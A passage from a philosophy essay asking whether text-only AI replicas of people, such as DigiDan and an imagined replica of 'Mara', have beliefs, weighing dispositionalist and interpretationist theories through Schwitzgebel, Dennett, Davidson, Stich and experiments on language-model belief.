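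DigiDan, a real replica, gave four replies about free will that fail the condition on direct answers, and a self-contradictory answer about dogs that fails the condition on denials. The large survey studies provide evidence mainly about direct answers, so a replica could do well in them and still fail to bring up an opinion when it was relevant or to draw any consequences from it.

The conditions for belief* also differ from the conditions for being a good replica. If Mara has never made up her mind about the new ferry, an accurate replica of her should waver too, and so will have no belief* about it. An accurate replica of Geraldine should deny that her son smokes in some conversations and admit it in others, which would make it an in-between case of belief*. An inaccurate replica of Mara that always took the same view of the ferry would have a belief* that she lacks.

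Schwitzgebel says that, in the present sense of "belief", even a system that plainly has beliefs* would be at best an in-between case of a believer. But he predicts that people will mostly stop distinguishing belief* from belief in everyday speech. He imagines a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it left the pills, finds them gone and asks whether somebody moved them. People will find it natural to say that the robot thought the pills were there. If the meaning of "believe" shifts accordingly, the replica inference will become easier to accept without any change in the replicas.

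### Why DigiDan's makers denied that it had opinions

Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that DigiDan does not have Dennett's opinions, partly on the grounds that it has no "cognitive model of the world". This is a surprising reason for a superficialist like Eric Schwitzgebel to give. In his article on superficialism, he says that even a skeptic should not rule out AI belief merely because the underlying architecture is different. If a cognitive model is a structure inside the system that represents how things are, then requiring one for belief is representationalism.

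A dispositionalist could still treat such a structure as evidence about a system's dispositions. A system without any internal model of bridges, traffic and weight might answer familiar questions correctly but get unfamiliar ones wrong, so its lack of a model would be a reason to expect patchy dispositions. This matters because the theory requires a robust pattern of dispositions, which the architecture has to support. But if the system turns out to have that pattern, the lack of a model is no longer a reason to doubt it. The lack of a model could not show that Mara's replica is missing any verbal dispositions, because the example stipulates that the replica has all of them.

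"Cognitive model" could also be understood in dispositional terms. Someone who has a model of the town, in this sense, will adjust many answers at once when one fact changes. If Mara is told that the river has risen by two meters, she revises what she thinks about the bridge, the riverside path and the ferry. A system that changed only its answer about the river would lack a model of the town, and an observer could discover this by asking questions. On this reading, the reason is consistent with dispositionalism but adds little to the conditions on inference and consistency. The paper also has three authors, who need not have written its conclusion to fit one author's theory of belief.

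A dispositionalist can use some of the facts in the same paper as they stand. DigiDan's conflicting and self-contradictory answers are good reasons to deny that it had a settled opinion on those subjects. It also made statements that Dennett would have rejected, which is a reason to deny that it had Dennett's opinion, though it might have had another. That it had no memory of earlier questions is a weaker reason to deny that it had an opinion. A man with amnesia may forget every conversation about free will and still give the same considered answer each time someone asks, and it would be odd to say that he has no view.

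These reasons depend on how good the replica is and might not apply to a better one. But any replica made only of text, however consistent, could not act with a body, and whether it has experiences would still be in doubt. A dispositionalist who wants to deny that Mara's replica has beliefs has to rely on these two points.

### Are there stereotypes for beliefs at all?

Moore and Botterill think the whole account fails even for people. They point out that what people do because of a belief depends on the rest of their mental life. Socrates, for example, believed that his cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Schwitzgebel would treat such a case as an exception under the "all else equal" clause. Moore and Botterill reply that for most beliefs there is no normal behavior for the exceptions to depart from.

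Moore and Botterill concede that a few beliefs have something like a stereotype. People who believe that it is raining tend to take umbrellas, because most people want to stay dry. But someone who believes that it is 6:30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train, and would do something else on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has almost no connection with what most people want or do. Its only typical effect is that believers who want to be informative will say so if asked. Moore and Botterill call this a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism and find it "lamentably thin". This version also leaves out animals, and human beliefs that nobody could put into words, such as a belief about what lavender smells like. They conclude that beliefs are stored information, which people use in endlessly different ways. Greed and a short temper,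 by contrast, show in behavior in definite ways.

The best reply is that the stereotype already includes the unusual cases. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She normally refuses to wear them but might do so to repel an unwanted suitor, and he counts that readiness as part of the belief. By the same reasoning, believing that a cup is lethal includes being ready to drink from it if one has resolved to die. The list of dispositions for believing that it is 6:30 is very long, but they all follow from Stalnaker's formula, which says that the believer is disposed to do whatever would serve her desires if it were 6:30.

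The reply also works for beliefs that people rarely act on. Moore and Botterill describe someone with geological training who believes that the rocks under an old tin mine contain lithium. The belief has no practical effect until industry urgently needs lithium for batteries, when it connects with many desires. Moore and Botterill use the example to show that a belief's links with action can change. A dispositionalist can answer that the person was disposed all along to act on the belief if lithium became valuable.

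This answers the counterexamples, but Moore and Botterill have a deeper objection. The dispositions are united only by making sense given *p*, which suggests to them that the information comes first and the dispositions are its effects. Ryle also saw this unity, writing that the skater's shudders and warnings "hang together on a common propositional hook", but he did not think that what unified them had to be an item in the skater's head. Representationalists and dispositionalists disagree mainly about whether such a pattern needs an inner cause of that kind, and examples like Socrates do not settle the question.

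Moore and Botterill's classification also shows that a dispositionalist's verdict on a replica should vary with the proposition. Mara's belief about the bridge affects where she walks and how she feels when she gets there, and the replica has no such dispositions. Her belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena leads her to do little except answer a question, correct a mistake or draw an inference, and the replica does these things as well as she does. The replica is therefore much closer to sharing her belief about Napoleon than her belief about the bridge.

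## Can dispositions to speak be enough without action or feeling?

A verbal replica lacks much of what makes up Mara's belief about the bridge. But some people cannot act on their beliefs at all, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. A defender of the replica can therefore ask why its lack of a body should matter.

### Believers who cannot act

If Mara were paralyzed and could only spell out words by blinking, she would still believe that the bridge is unsafe, and she would still worry when her family were late home.

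In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature incapable of acting on them. A Weather Watcher might expect rain and hope that it holds off, but could never take shelter. Unlike Mara, who would have lost the ability to act, the Weather Watchers never had it. If they have beliefs, then never having had a body does not by itself rule out a replica having beliefs too.

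These examples show that belief doesn't require action, but the defender needs to show more than that. People accept the Weather Watchers as believers because of their inner lives. Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that without their experiences and inferences, there would be no reason to regard them as believing anything. The replica has dispositions to speak, but nobody has shown that it also has an inner life, as the paralyzed Mara does.

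The defender might try to drop the requirements of action and experience separately. Paralysis suggests that belief doesn't require action, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's aliens, who seem to have beliefs whether or not they are conscious, suggest that it doesn't require experience. But a believer might still need at least one of the two. Similarly, Mara can recognize her sister by voice in the dark or by sight through a window, but she may not recognize her if she can neither see nor hear her.

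In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) offer a closer parallel by imagining a human who can act only by producing text. They see no barrier to that person having beliefs and desires. Much human action already takes place in text. If Mara emails the council and it closes the bridge, she has done something about the bridge by sending the email, and her replica would write the same email. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the other role. Each offer is a choice made in text. These examples show that a text-only system can do more than describe things, but they don't show that belief is possible without experience, since the imagined human presumably has feelings.

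The defender's best examples are beliefs that people express almost entirely in words. Dennett believed that people have free will, and for decades he acted on that belief mainly by writing, lecturing and arguing. Someone who disagreed with him could otherwise live in much the same way. A replica that could argue for free will as Dennett did, against any opponent, would have nearly all the outward dispositions that go with the belief.

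### Does lacking a body excuse a replica?

Schwitzgebel counts paralysis as an excuse for not acting on a belief, and he treats the Weather Watchers' inability to act the same way, although it is permanent.

An excuse only removes a reason for denying that someone has a belief. A doctor's note keeps a student from failing an exam she missed, but it doesn't earn her a pass. The replica therefore needs other evidence that it has the belief.

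A defender might attribute dispositions to act to the replica by saying that it *would* avoid the bridge if it had a body. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against a similar move in discussing Strawson's view of desire. If the conditions for a disposition are broad enough, we can always say that someone with a desire would act on it if able. By that standard, a road sign reading "Unsafe bridge" would also avoid the bridge if someone gave it legs, eyes and a wish to stay alive. So the imagined change has to leave the thing itself much as it is.

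A fairer test would leave the replica as it is and connect it to a machine. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Google's PaLM-E system joins a language model to a robotic limb, which can pick out a bag of potato chips from a counter on request. Engineers could similarly ask Mara's replica which way to turn at each junction and pass its answers to a car's steering. Since the replica gives the answers Mara would give, the car would turn away from the bridge. For a perfect replica, the lack of a body is a fairly good excuse for the missing behavior, because a simple connection would be enough to produce it.

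But the car would turn the way Mara *says* she would turn, and people don't always do what they say they would do.

### When words and conduct part

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) discusses people who sincerely say one thing but are disposed to act as if the opposite were true. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet the black students in her classes never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them writes an excellent essay than when a white or Asian student does, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

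Another example is Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism, who sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Ben, the commuter who drove toward a closed bridge, does so again the next day, although he had understood at once that he would need another route. Geraldine is similarly divided, since she denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late.

If Juliet's sincere words do not determine what she believes, then a replica that copies only those words leaves out part of her belief. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* defines intellectualism as the view that belief's connection to speech or conscious judgment takes priority over its connection to action. On this view, people whose words and conduct conflict believe what they say. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend a view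 of this kind, holding that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls automatic and habitual reactions "aliefs" instead, so Juliet would believe in equality but have racist aliefs.

This view is the most favorable to a replica because the automatic reactions the replica lacks would not be part of belief. But Juliet's words matter here because they express her judgment, so the replica would have to make a judgment as well as produce the words.

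Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon walks the right way out of his office without thinking. He also suspects that Juliet's stated view depends partly on her politics and would be slow to change if the evidence changed. If he is right, responsiveness to evidence does not distinguish what people say from how they react.

David Hunter takes nearly the opposite view, that Juliet believes what her conduct reflects but is alienated from that belief. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this, because Juliet's students have more reason to care how she treats them than what she says in a debate. But he objects that it leaves out her own best assessment of the evidence. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom defends a third view, that a person's confidence can change sharply with context. Kaipeng, for example, might be sure that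 death is not bad until he faces it. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. He concludes that she is an in-between case.

Suppose engineers built a replica of Juliet from her published arguments alone. What it shared with her would depend on which view is right:

| View | What Juliet believes | What the replica would share |
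|---|---|---|
| Sincere judgment settles belief | That the races are equally intelligent | Her belief, if its words express a judgment |
| Conduct settles belief | That they are not | Only the opinion that she states against her own belief |
| Belief shifts with context | It depends on her situation | What she believes when she is arguing about the subject |
| She is an in-between case | Neither, quite | The egalitarian part of a mixed pattern |

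A replica with *all* of Juliet's verbal dispositions would share more of her bias, because she expresses some of it in words, such as her comments on essays. Ben's mistake also affects what he says. He forgets that his new route passes the dry cleaner's and persuades his spouse to collect the cleaning. A perfect verbal replica of Ben would make the same request, but it would lack his disposition to drive toward the bridge, just as Juliet's would lack her surprise.

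A defender can also point out that Juliet's reactions conflict with her words, whereas the replica has no known reactions that conflict with what it says. The examples show that sincere words are not enough for belief when the speaker's other dispositions conflict with them, but leave open whether words might be enough when there is no such conflict.

The difficulty for this reply is that people normally rely on someone's words because they expect the speaker to act and feel accordingly. If a neighbor says that the bridge is unsafe, Mara can expect him to keep off it. Schwitzgebel points out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that talk of belief is useful because people who have some of the relevant dispositions tend to have many of the others. Nobody has established that replicas' dispositions go together in this way.

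The link between belief and behavior is complicated even in people. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that earlier theories have not explained when a particular belief influences behavior, although laypeople often assume that beliefs are the main cause of what people do. The absence of one expected action is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks a belief, but a text-only replica performs no bodily actions at all.

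Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for requiring more than words. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that a demanding conception of belief expresses our values better and encourages people to examine themselves. This gives Juliet good reason to hesitate before concluding that she believes in equality. The argument is weaker for a text-only replica, which has no bodily conduct to compare with its words.

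### Mrs. T

Even someone who thinks that dispositions to speak can be enough for belief has to say how many things a person must be disposed to say, and how well connected they must be. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. As a young woman she took an active interest in politics, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how it had affected the politics of the day.

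In her seventies Mrs. T began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She first forgot recent events, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated if someone asked what had happened to him. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or even what dying was. Stich reports that almost everyone he asked thought it clear that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

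Stich used the case against theories that identify a belief by the causal powers of a sentence stored in the head. If Mrs. T's other memories came back, the stored sentence would interact with them as it used to, so these theories imply that she still has the belief. The case is equally a problem for the simple dispositionalist view that assent is enough for belief, because Mrs. T assents every time.

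A dispositionalist who requires a broad pattern can agree with the people Stich asked that Mrs. T has lost her belief about McKinley. She will not say that he is dead or that somebody killed him, and she cannot draw any conclusion from the one sentence she has kept. The evidence that convinces people is entirely verbal, since the story includes nothing about what she does or feels. So the case counts against treating isolated words as enough for belief, but it also suggests that people treat a wide network of connected words as a sign of belief.

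Stich's other examples show that the network can be wider or narrower. When his eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from the one the boy would express with the same words after a decade or two of interest in science. Stich also imagines a man, Paul, who has acquired a single sentence of a future physics, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers". Paul sometimes says it, but he has no other beliefs to connect it with, and Stich thinks that in ordinary terms it hardly counts as a belief.

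Mara's replica easily passes this test. It can say what makes a bridge unsafe, what might happen to a bus on this bridge and what an engineer ought to check. A real replica might do much worse, and a short questionnaire could miss the problem. Mrs. T, for example, would have answered correctly if a researcher had asked her only what happened to McKinley.

### Evidence from the world

Mara can also go and look at the bridge. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that something has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that many dogmatic people fail to do this and still have beliefs. They also argue that language models can do it. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. It put the probability that a marble drawn at random was red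 at 99.9%, and lowered this to zero when they added that the drawn marble was small.

One could object that the model has only received more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told things is a way of encountering new facts. Text connects a model to the world indirectly, but people are also connected to the world indirectly, through their sense organs.

Their comparison with dogmatic people is weak, because even a dogmatic person would usually notice that a bridge had collapsed. Their point about testimony is stronger. If Mara were in hospital and heard about the bridge only from visitors, she could check one visitor's report only by asking another, but she would still have beliefs about the bridge. A replica that revises its answers when people bring it news is in a similar position, at least while it retains the news.

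Cappelen and Dever also propose what they call a toy model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs, on which it believes something because it is disposed to say it. The disposition need not reflect any earlier state of belief. This is close to the strongest form of the claim that words are enough for belief. As it stands, the model is too simple, because Mrs. T was disposed to say that McKinley was assassinated but seems not to have believed it.

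### What tools and time add

Many current models act as well as talk. A coding agent, for example, can break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change its plan when they fail. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. If engineers gave Mara's replica email, a taxi account and a lasting memory, it could look up the latest inspection report and book taxis that go the long way round. It could also write to the council, and write again a month later if it got no answer.

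Observers could then compare what the replica says about the bridge with what it does. If it kept paying for longer journeys, that would give evidence of a belief about the bridge that conversation alone could not. If it called the bridge unsafe and then sent a courier across it, its conduct would contradict its words, as Ben's does. A text-only replica has far fewer opportunities to act in line with what it says or against it.

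Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution about such agents. A user's prompt sets the agent's goals, and many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behavior also reflects several influences, including their original training, later fine-tuning and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority.

The lack of memory is the easiest of these problems to fix, and the agents in Smallville already kept a written record of what they observed. Goals that come from someone else do not seem to rule out belief, since a driver whose employer tells her to find a safe route still forms beliefs about bridges. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem, because if an agent's goals change with the wording of its instructions, it is hard to tell whether it booked the longer route because of the bridge or because of something in the prompt.

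Tools could also give the replica a firmer belief while making it a less accurate copy of Mara. Park and colleagues' replicas matched people's opinions better than their choices in games. A replica that agrees with everything Mara says about the bridge might always book the longer route, even on a day when Mara would have risked the crossing because she was late.

### How far words go for different beliefs

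Dispositions to speak come closest to being enough for abstract beliefs, such as a view on free will. If a replica's answers are stable and it can defend them and draw out their consequences, a behavioral dispositionalist has little reason to deny that it has the belief. On phenomenal dispositionalism, the replica is still an in-between case if it never experiences agreeing with what it says. Some beliefs only sound abstract, such as Kaipeng's view that death is not bad. Much of believing this consists in how one faces death.

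A text-only replica has a substantial part of the pattern of dispositions that belongs to a practical belief. In the case of Mara's belief about the bridge, it can give the same warnings and advice as she does, but it can't avoid the bridge. A replica that also acts through tools, consistently with what it says, has most of what a purely behavioral theory could require.

Dispositions to speak are a much smaller part of emotional beliefs. If Mara believes that her brother betrayed her, she feels hurt when he calls and relieved when he apologizes. Her replica could describe the hurt exactly as she would. But if it feels nothing, it lacks the dispositions that matter most to this belief, and giving it tools would not supply them.

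Whether verbal dispositions are enough for a perceptual belief depends largely on whether the believer can put it into words. If someone tells the replica that the river looks higher than it did yesterday, the replica can take this into account, and a model that accepts images could compare two photographs. But when Mara piloted ships past the bridge, she could tell from the feel of the current when to turn the wheel, and she could never explain how. A replica with all of her verbal dispositions could not explain it either, and it could not steer the ship.

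## What does interpretationism say about a replica?

Interpretationists consider only behavior that an outside observer could see, so they can leave open what Mara's replica feels. They ask whether an observer could make sense of the replica by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On most versions of the theory, a good enough replica has beliefs, but Donald Davidson's version excludes any replica that only takes in and produces text.

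### Beliefs and desires together

An interpretationist assigns a whole set of beliefs and desires at once, and each belief depends on its place in the set, whereas a dispositionalist can take one belief at a time and list the dispositions that go with it. Suppose Mara takes a longer route to avoid a bridge. She may think that the bridge will probably fall, or she may think that the risk is tiny but be terrified of drowning. Either would explain the detour. If she also warns a neighbor who swims well, and refuses to bet that the bridge will last the winter, the belief that the bridge is unsafe explains everything she does, but her fear of drowning does not.

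Stalnaker's dispositional formula also ties beliefs to desires, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard the remaining difference between dispositionalism and interpretationism as one of emphasis. Interpretationists stress how attributing beliefs and desires unifies an agent's behavior. For example, if we didn't attribute the goal of holding a party to the Smallville agent, its day would look like a long list of unconnected conversations.

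*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 formulation of interpretationism: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. This formulation does not mention consciousness, a body or a brain. Chalmers says that a system that passes a test of this kind has "quasi-beliefs", whether or not it really believes anything.

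### Dennett's stances and patterns

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whom DigiDan imitated, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics, as when predicting a diver's path to the water. An observer taking the design stance assumes that a thing will work as it should, and so expects a jogger's pulse to rise on a hill. An observer taking the intentional stance assigns beliefs and desires to a system and expects it to act rationally on them. In the encyclopedia's example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These movements have little in common physically, but an observer who supposes that Heddy believes a hurricane may be coming can see why they go together and predict what she will do next.

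For Dennett, to have beliefs is to show a pattern of this kind. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he held that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it, even if the description gets some details wrong. The encyclopedia compares beliefs, on this view, to the equator, which isn't marked on the ground, though it is still true that some countries lie on it and others don't.

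Mara's replica seems to have such a pattern. An observer taking the design stance knows that it predicts words from its general training and her letters, but cannot work out from this what it will tell a cyclist. If the observer instead takes the intentional stance, they suppose that the replica believes the bridge is unsafe and wants no one to be hurt. They can then predict that it will send the cyclist another way, object to a school trip across the bridge and ask what the inspector found. As long as such predictions succeed, the replica has the belief by Dennett's standard.

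Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a good explanation of this kind should make predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but predicts almost nothing, because nobody can tell when the apple has this desire except by seeing whether it falls. Explaining why someone buys coffee by her desire for coffee predicts much more, including that she won't want another cup after drinking several and that she may want one again tomorrow.

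These criteria give an interpretationist a reason not to rely on a judge's impressions. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, fools someone for an hour. That person would think beliefs and desires best explained its replies, but would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock responses predicts its replies better, including its mistakes. So a replica could pass for Mara with all her friends and still lack her beliefs, if some simpler account of how it works predicted its replies better.

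An interpretationist can still attribute beliefs to a model that makes a few errors. Beliefs don't explain people's shivers or slips of the tongue, and Lederman and Mahowald treat a model's isolated errors similarly. In their example, a model has learned that someone called Lu is a professor of French history, and then says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard. If it then says that Lu's office is in Cambridge, attributing a belief about Harvard still helps to predict what it writes. The attribution would be useless if the model named a different university every time. DigiDan's four answers about free will were closer to that kind of inconsistency, so an interpretationist has little reason to credit it with a view on the subject, however much it sounded like Dennett.

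### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson starts from a harder problem than Dennett's. An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or translator. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time, because identifying either depends on knowing the other. Davidson calls this radical interpretation. On his view, something has beliefs only if an interpreter could in principle interpret it this way.

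The interpreter must start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. If the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever a bus arrives, the interpreter should take it to mean that a bus is arriving. If it meant that an elephant was arriving, the speaker would be wrong every time.

Suppose Mara spoke such a language. An interpreter could walk through town with her, notice what she said when they reached the bridge, and watch her turn back. With only the replica's text, the interpreter would know which strings follow which, but would never see which objects or events prompted them. Charity would not help, because the interpreter could not tell what the speaker ought to be right about. Someone who had already learned the language from Mara could easily read the replica's answers, but only by relying on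 what she had taught them.

Charity causes a difficulty even for an interpreter who knows the language. The replica says "I piloted ships past that bridge", which is false if "I" refers to a computer program. It makes many similar claims about its childhood, its brother and its house. An interpreter who wants to avoid attributing so many errors has a reason to doubt that the replica is sincerely talking about itself.

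In later work, Davidson explicitly required contact with a shared world. He argued that thoughts are about particular things because at least two creatures respond both to each other and to the same things around them. A child learns "bridge" from adults who see the same bridge. This requirement would exclude a text-only replica, however good its answers. It need not exclude a robot that had learned its words by interacting with people and the things they talked about. A replica with a camera and regular human company is harder to classify, because it would now have the right kind of contact but would have acquired its vocabulary without it.

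Davidson thought that a perfect match in behavior could not make up for a missing history. In a thought experiment from 1987, lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends just as he would have. Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts, because it never learned its words from the things they stand for. On this view, the case for attributing thoughts to Mara's replica is even weaker, because it has only her verbal dispositions, while Swampman has all of Davidson's behavioral ones.

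Few people who met Swampman would naturally say that it had no idea where it lived. An interpretationist like Dennett has no reason to say so either, since the intentional stance makes Swampman's behavior as predictable as Davidson's was. In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel groups Dennett and Davidson together because both make belief depend on behavior and environment rather than inner architecture. They disagree about a text-only replica because Davidson requires much more of the environment.

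### Dennett on machines

In his early work, Dennett wrote that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, meaning systems whose behavior people can predict most efficiently from the intentional stance (quoted in Stephen Stich, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). He treated this as a practical matter, separate from whether a computer *really* has beliefs. By 1981 he no longer separated the two questions, and held that any system the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). He accepted that a sophisticated enough chess program would therefore have beliefs, because its opponent does best by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and believes that nobody will give up a rook for a pawn.

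In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Dennett warned against handing control of civilization to "artificial agents that can't think". The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) prints his full answer to DigiDan's makers. He wrote that engineers have already built "digital boxes of truths" that can generate more truths, but he denied that these smart machines have beliefs, on the grounds that they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby.

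Most of the experts who took the DigiDan test did not recognize this as Dennett's view, and he came to think it incomplete. He told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer attributes to it beliefs about the rules and the positions of the pieces, and a desire for checkmate.

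With this addition, Dennett's 2022 answer is consistent with his earlier view of chess machines. A chess program uses its information to move its queen out of danger, while a box of truths only produces more truths. It is less clear whether Mara's replica is more like the program or the box. A chess program's moves are also just symbols sent to an opponent, and it would be odd to count "queen to d2" as an action but not "don't cross the bridge". The more important difference may be autonomy, since the program pursues checkmate through a whole game while the replica only responds to questions. If Dennett's objection is about autonomy, it would be weaker against a replica that had a goal and tools, even without a body.

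Dennett's last warnings about AI were about deception. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a 2022 interview with him for the idea that presenting a machine's text as a real person's opinion is a kind of counterfeiting. The blog Crooked Timber reports that he wrote about "counterfeit people" in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He argued that people naturally adopt the intentional stance toward anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that even experts find this "almost impossible to resist".

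This warning is consistent with Dennett's decades-long argument that the intentional stance reveals real believers. The warning is about how readily people adopt the stance, while his theory concerns how well its predictions hold up afterward. People adopt it toward ELIZA too, and the predictions fail. Being a person also takes more than having beliefs, as the chess program shows. And a banknote is counterfeit because of where it came from, while origin plays no part in Dennett's account of belief, so a replica passed off as Mara would be a counterfeit Mara even if it believed everything she does.

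His views are therefore more consistent than they first appear, although his 2022 answer, as written, contradicts his view of chess machines. His 1981 standard supports the claim that Mara's replica has beliefs, but his 2022 standard counts against it unless giving advice is a way of acting.

### The argument from new names

Davidson's requirement implies that a text-only model's words are not about anything, at least not because of anything the model thinks. Lederman and Mahowald argue, however, that some of what models write is hard to explain unless the models have thoughts.

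Lederman and Mahowald challenge a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words get their meaning from human words in its training text, as the words on a photocopy get theirs from the original. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. A program that replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from meaningful text.

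New names are a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" served on the Committee of Public Safety in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody had ever used that name for him, so the reference can't come from the training text. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

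On a standard theory of names, which they take from Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something by it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply the intention, and find a problem with each:

- **People who rated the model's answers in training.** A model that never had such feedback could probably do the task well enough too.
- **The model's makers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
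- **The user.** A program that generates prompts at random might produce this request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain" on the night before wet weather. Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be a word.

If the model itself has beliefs and intentions, the problem disappears. Interpretationism explains how it could have them without being conscious. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have these states.

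The argument depends on the premise that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires intentions, but they think it implausible that models have the right ones, and so conclude that what models write has no literal meaning. That conclusion is hard to accept, since users learn things from these sentences every day. A critic can reject the premise without going that far. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that a model's ordinary sentences are meaningful and only its invented names fail to refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the appeal to design, arguing that a model's output can have meaning and be true or false because of what its designers intended.

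Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of what the replica inference needs. Suppose Mara's replica starts calling a cracked pier of the bridge "the Limper". If the name refers, the replica has an intention about that pier and presumably some beliefs about it, but it would not follow that the replica thinks the bridge is unsafe. An interpretationist has to find out which beliefs a system has by seeing which ones predict what it does.

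### One hidden number, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by asking whether a single number, representing how strongly a model believes a claim, can predict the model's answers to many different questions about that claim. Their experiment covered nine ordinary language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, but no replicas.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case had one unknown fact:

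- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- whether one condition of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. In three, it had to estimate how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In one, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it had to make a decision under stated terms. Four of these gave a probability above which the model should say yes, four offered a bet, and four gave how much worse a missed case would be than a false alarm.

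Smolin and Wilder matched the terms so that a consistent agent would treat the three versions alike. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that puts the probability at 15% should therefore take the bets that win 9 or 19 points and refuse the other two. It should also agree to screen the patient if the stated threshold is 10%, but not if it is 20%.

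Their statistical model gives each case a hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no question,

log-odds of answering yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same in all 500 cases, and each case has its own *z*, which stays the same across all 16 questions. Because *b* must be positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like these, a single number could encode any behavior.

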